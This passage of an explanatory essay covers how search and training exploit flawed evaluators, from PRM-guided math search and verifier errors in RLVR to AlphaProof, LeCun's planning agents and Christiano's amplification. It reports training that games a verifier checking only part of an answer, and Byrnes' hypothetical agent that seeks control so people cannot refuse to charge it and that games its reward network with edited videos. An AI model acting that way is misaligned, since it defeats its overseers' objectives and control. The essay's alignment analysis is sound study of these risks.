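| Level 2 | +23.0% | −6.0% |
| Level 3 | +21.3% | −15.6% |
| Level 4 | +17.7% | −19.3% |
| Level 5 | +7.0% | −23.9% |

The search is better when it can produce only one solution and worse when it can produce 32, especially on hard problems. Yu and colleagues looked for the cause by completing partial solutions many times to see which could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had found a promising partial solution and discarded it.

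Coverage favours repeated sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct, even though someone still has to pick out the correct one. In chess, the rules decide the result at the end of each line. Both studies also used small models, and a better evaluator would change the point at which search stops helping, but the cause of the failures is more general.

### Why search seeks out errors

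Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, worked out how the failures arise. Suppose a search has N⁺ partial solutions that can still succeed and N⁻ that can't. The evaluator's score is the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the true values of the two groups differ by Γ. If the search keeps only the highest score, it picks a dead end with a probability of at least

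Φ(λ/σ)^N⁺ · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N⁻]

for any cutoff λ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. The first factor is the chance that no good candidate gets a lucky boost above the cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one dead end gets a boost large enough to overcome the gap and pass it.

With one good candidate, a gap of 2σ, a cutoff of 0 and seven dead ends, the probability of choosing wrongly is at least 0.5 × (1 − 0.977⁷), or about 7%. With 63 dead ends, it is at least 38%. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search gives it more chances to make a large mistake. Generating more candidates usually adds good ones too, so more search helps if the language model proposes enough good candidates.

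The errors then accumulate over the solution. If a search has a 5% chance of dropping every good candidate at each step, its chance of still having one after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. AlphaZero is less prone to this because it never deletes a branch and can return to a neglected move. Averaging evaluations also dampens isolated errors. Joo and Klabjan argue that MCTS can reduce the problem but not remove it, because any search that favours high scores also favours positions whose scores are too high.

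Random noise is also the easier case, because errors can be similar for similar candidates. Joo and Klabjan's remedy chooses a group of partial solutions that maximises

Σ sᵢ − B · √(Σ Kᵢⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score of candidate i, Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of candidates i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and B reflects how wrong the evaluator may be. Two identical candidates incur a penalty of 2B, and two completely different ones a penalty of 1.41B. The search therefore avoids relying on a group that one mistake could overrate. This improved search guided by process reward models by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

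Joo and Klabjan also summarise several 2025 studies of best-of-N selection, in which results improve at first as N grows, then get worse as selection favours outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. KataGo's results on Go endgame puzzles showed a similar rise and fall, but there a solver could prove which moves were losing.

Training can exploit a flawed evaluator too, even if the evaluator is a fixed program. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checks only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair correct earns the same reward as a perfect answer. Without a verifier, a developer might reward the answer that many attempts agree on. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) warns that this can reinforce confident mistakes, because the attempts all come from one model and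 may share its bias.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Formal mathematics lies between chess and open-ended tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how promising the current state is, and a tree search explores the proposals. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof scored at silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

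The proposals are open-ended, as in the language-model searches above, but Lean supplies a fixed objective. Like a forced mate, a finished proof doesn't depend on the network's evaluations. It can even be easier to read than a forced mate, because it has to cover only the cases that its own steps create, while a forced mate has to cover every reply by the opponent. The network's evaluations still affect which proofs the search finds, so they can make it miss a proof, but they can't make Lean accept a false one.

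Judgement is needed earlier, when someone translates a problem into Lean. The checker verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what its writer meant. For example, Lean's mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0, so a translation that doesn't exclude zero may be a different problem from the original. A person overseeing AlphaProof can trust the proof without reading it, but has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the original problem.

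A failed proof search is also less informative than a lost game. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both players move at random, so early training always produces results to learn from. A random sequence of proof steps usually proves nothing, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

### Would explicit planning make agents easier to oversee?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also chairs the start-up AMI Labs, wants to build agents that plan explicitly. In the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, contrasts agents that map a situation directly to an action with agents that search for actions using a model of the world. The model predicts what each sequence of actions would lead to, and the search looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. For n steps, the total cost is roughly

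T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ),

where s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states, T measures how far the final state is from completing the task and G is a guardrail cost that penalises unsafe states.

In this design, people set the objective separately from the network that predicts the world. They could tighten a guardrail without retraining the agent and examine a plan before the agent carries it out. LeCun (2024) summed up the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." AMI Labs also lists controllability and safety among its goals, and LeCun considers world models crucial to taking safe and meaningful actions (Brown University, 2026).

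The record of such a search might be hard to read. LeCun illustrates planning at several levels with a trip from an office in New York to Paris. The upper level sets the goal of reaching the airport, and lower levels break it down into going to the street and taking a taxi. His slide labels these steps in words, but he wants the model to predict abstract representations that leave out irrelevant details, and he argues against models that generate pictures of the future. The nodes would then resemble MuZero's hidden states, and a person would need a decoder or probe to know that one of them means "at the airport".

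Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the hard part is the cost function. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examines the 2022 paper in which LeCun proposed the design. In that design, an "intrinsic cost" module that cannot be changed or retrained computes the agent's discomfort, and a trainable critic predicts future discomfort. LeCun's paper suggests terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, and others that reward the agent for being with humans or for their joy.

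Byrnes makes two main arguments. The first is that drives such as hunger, like many other goals, give an agent reasons to seek control. For example, an agent that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure that people can't refuse to charge it. The second concerns the terms meant to make the agent kind. LeCun's paper describes these only briefly, so Byrnes guesses how they would work. In his version, people label video frames for signs of human joy, praise or pain, a network learns to predict the labels, and the developers freeze the network inside the cost module.

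The network trained on human labels has to judge situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to predict scores for plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner searches for whatever scores best, including situations that the network or the critic misjudges. Byrnes imagines an agent that edits videos of happy people until some odd texture produces an extremely good score. A chess program can't do this, because its moves can't change the rules that decide who has won.

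The language-model experiments support the part of this argument about search and evaluation errors, since searches find and favour partial solutions that an evaluator overrates. The result was a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The claim that an agent would go on to resist human control is a prediction from theory, and neither side has tested LeCun's full design. Byrnes says nobody yet knows what to put in the cost module, but he doesn't say that the design must fail. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet the objections.

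Explicit planning can let an overseer see what an agent predicts, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's cost function is sound. If LeCun's agent proposed a dangerous plan and an overseer could read its predicted states, the overseer might catch the danger. But if a guardrail gave a harmful state a low cost, the plan's costs would look safe, and the overseer would have to recognise the harm independently. Similarly, a Go player would have to recognise that a ring of stones is unsafe even when KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning.

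### AlphaGo Zero as a model for safe training

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes that AlphaGo Zero's training cycle of search and imitation heads towards a fixed point, a policy that the search can no longer improve.

Christiano proposes keeping AlphaZero's training cycle but replacing the tree search. In capability amplification, a weak system answers a difficult question by calling itself many times, for example by splitting the question into parts, answering each and combining the answers. The system then learns to give the resulting answer directly, and the cycle starts again. If the starting system is close to what people want, and if amplification preserves this, the result could be both capable and safe without anyone writing down a reward function.

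The comparison with AlphaGo Zero fails on the second condition. Christiano says that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, the match between what the system does and what people want. A comment below the post gives the usual reason, that strongly optimising an imperfect objective moves the result away from what people intended. Another comment raises a doubt about the imitation step, because training a network to copy good decisions doesn't guarantee that it makes them for the same reasons or in new situations. Leela's forgotten puzzles are a small example, since the network's policy gets positions wrong that the search it imitates would solve.

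One commenter in the discussion argues that Go keeps the policy from drifting away from reality because every simulated game eventually has a winner. A reply agrees that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general. A system that splits a question into parts can check whether its answers agree with one another, but if it misunderstands the question in the same way each time, it has no equivalent of a game's result to expose the mistake.
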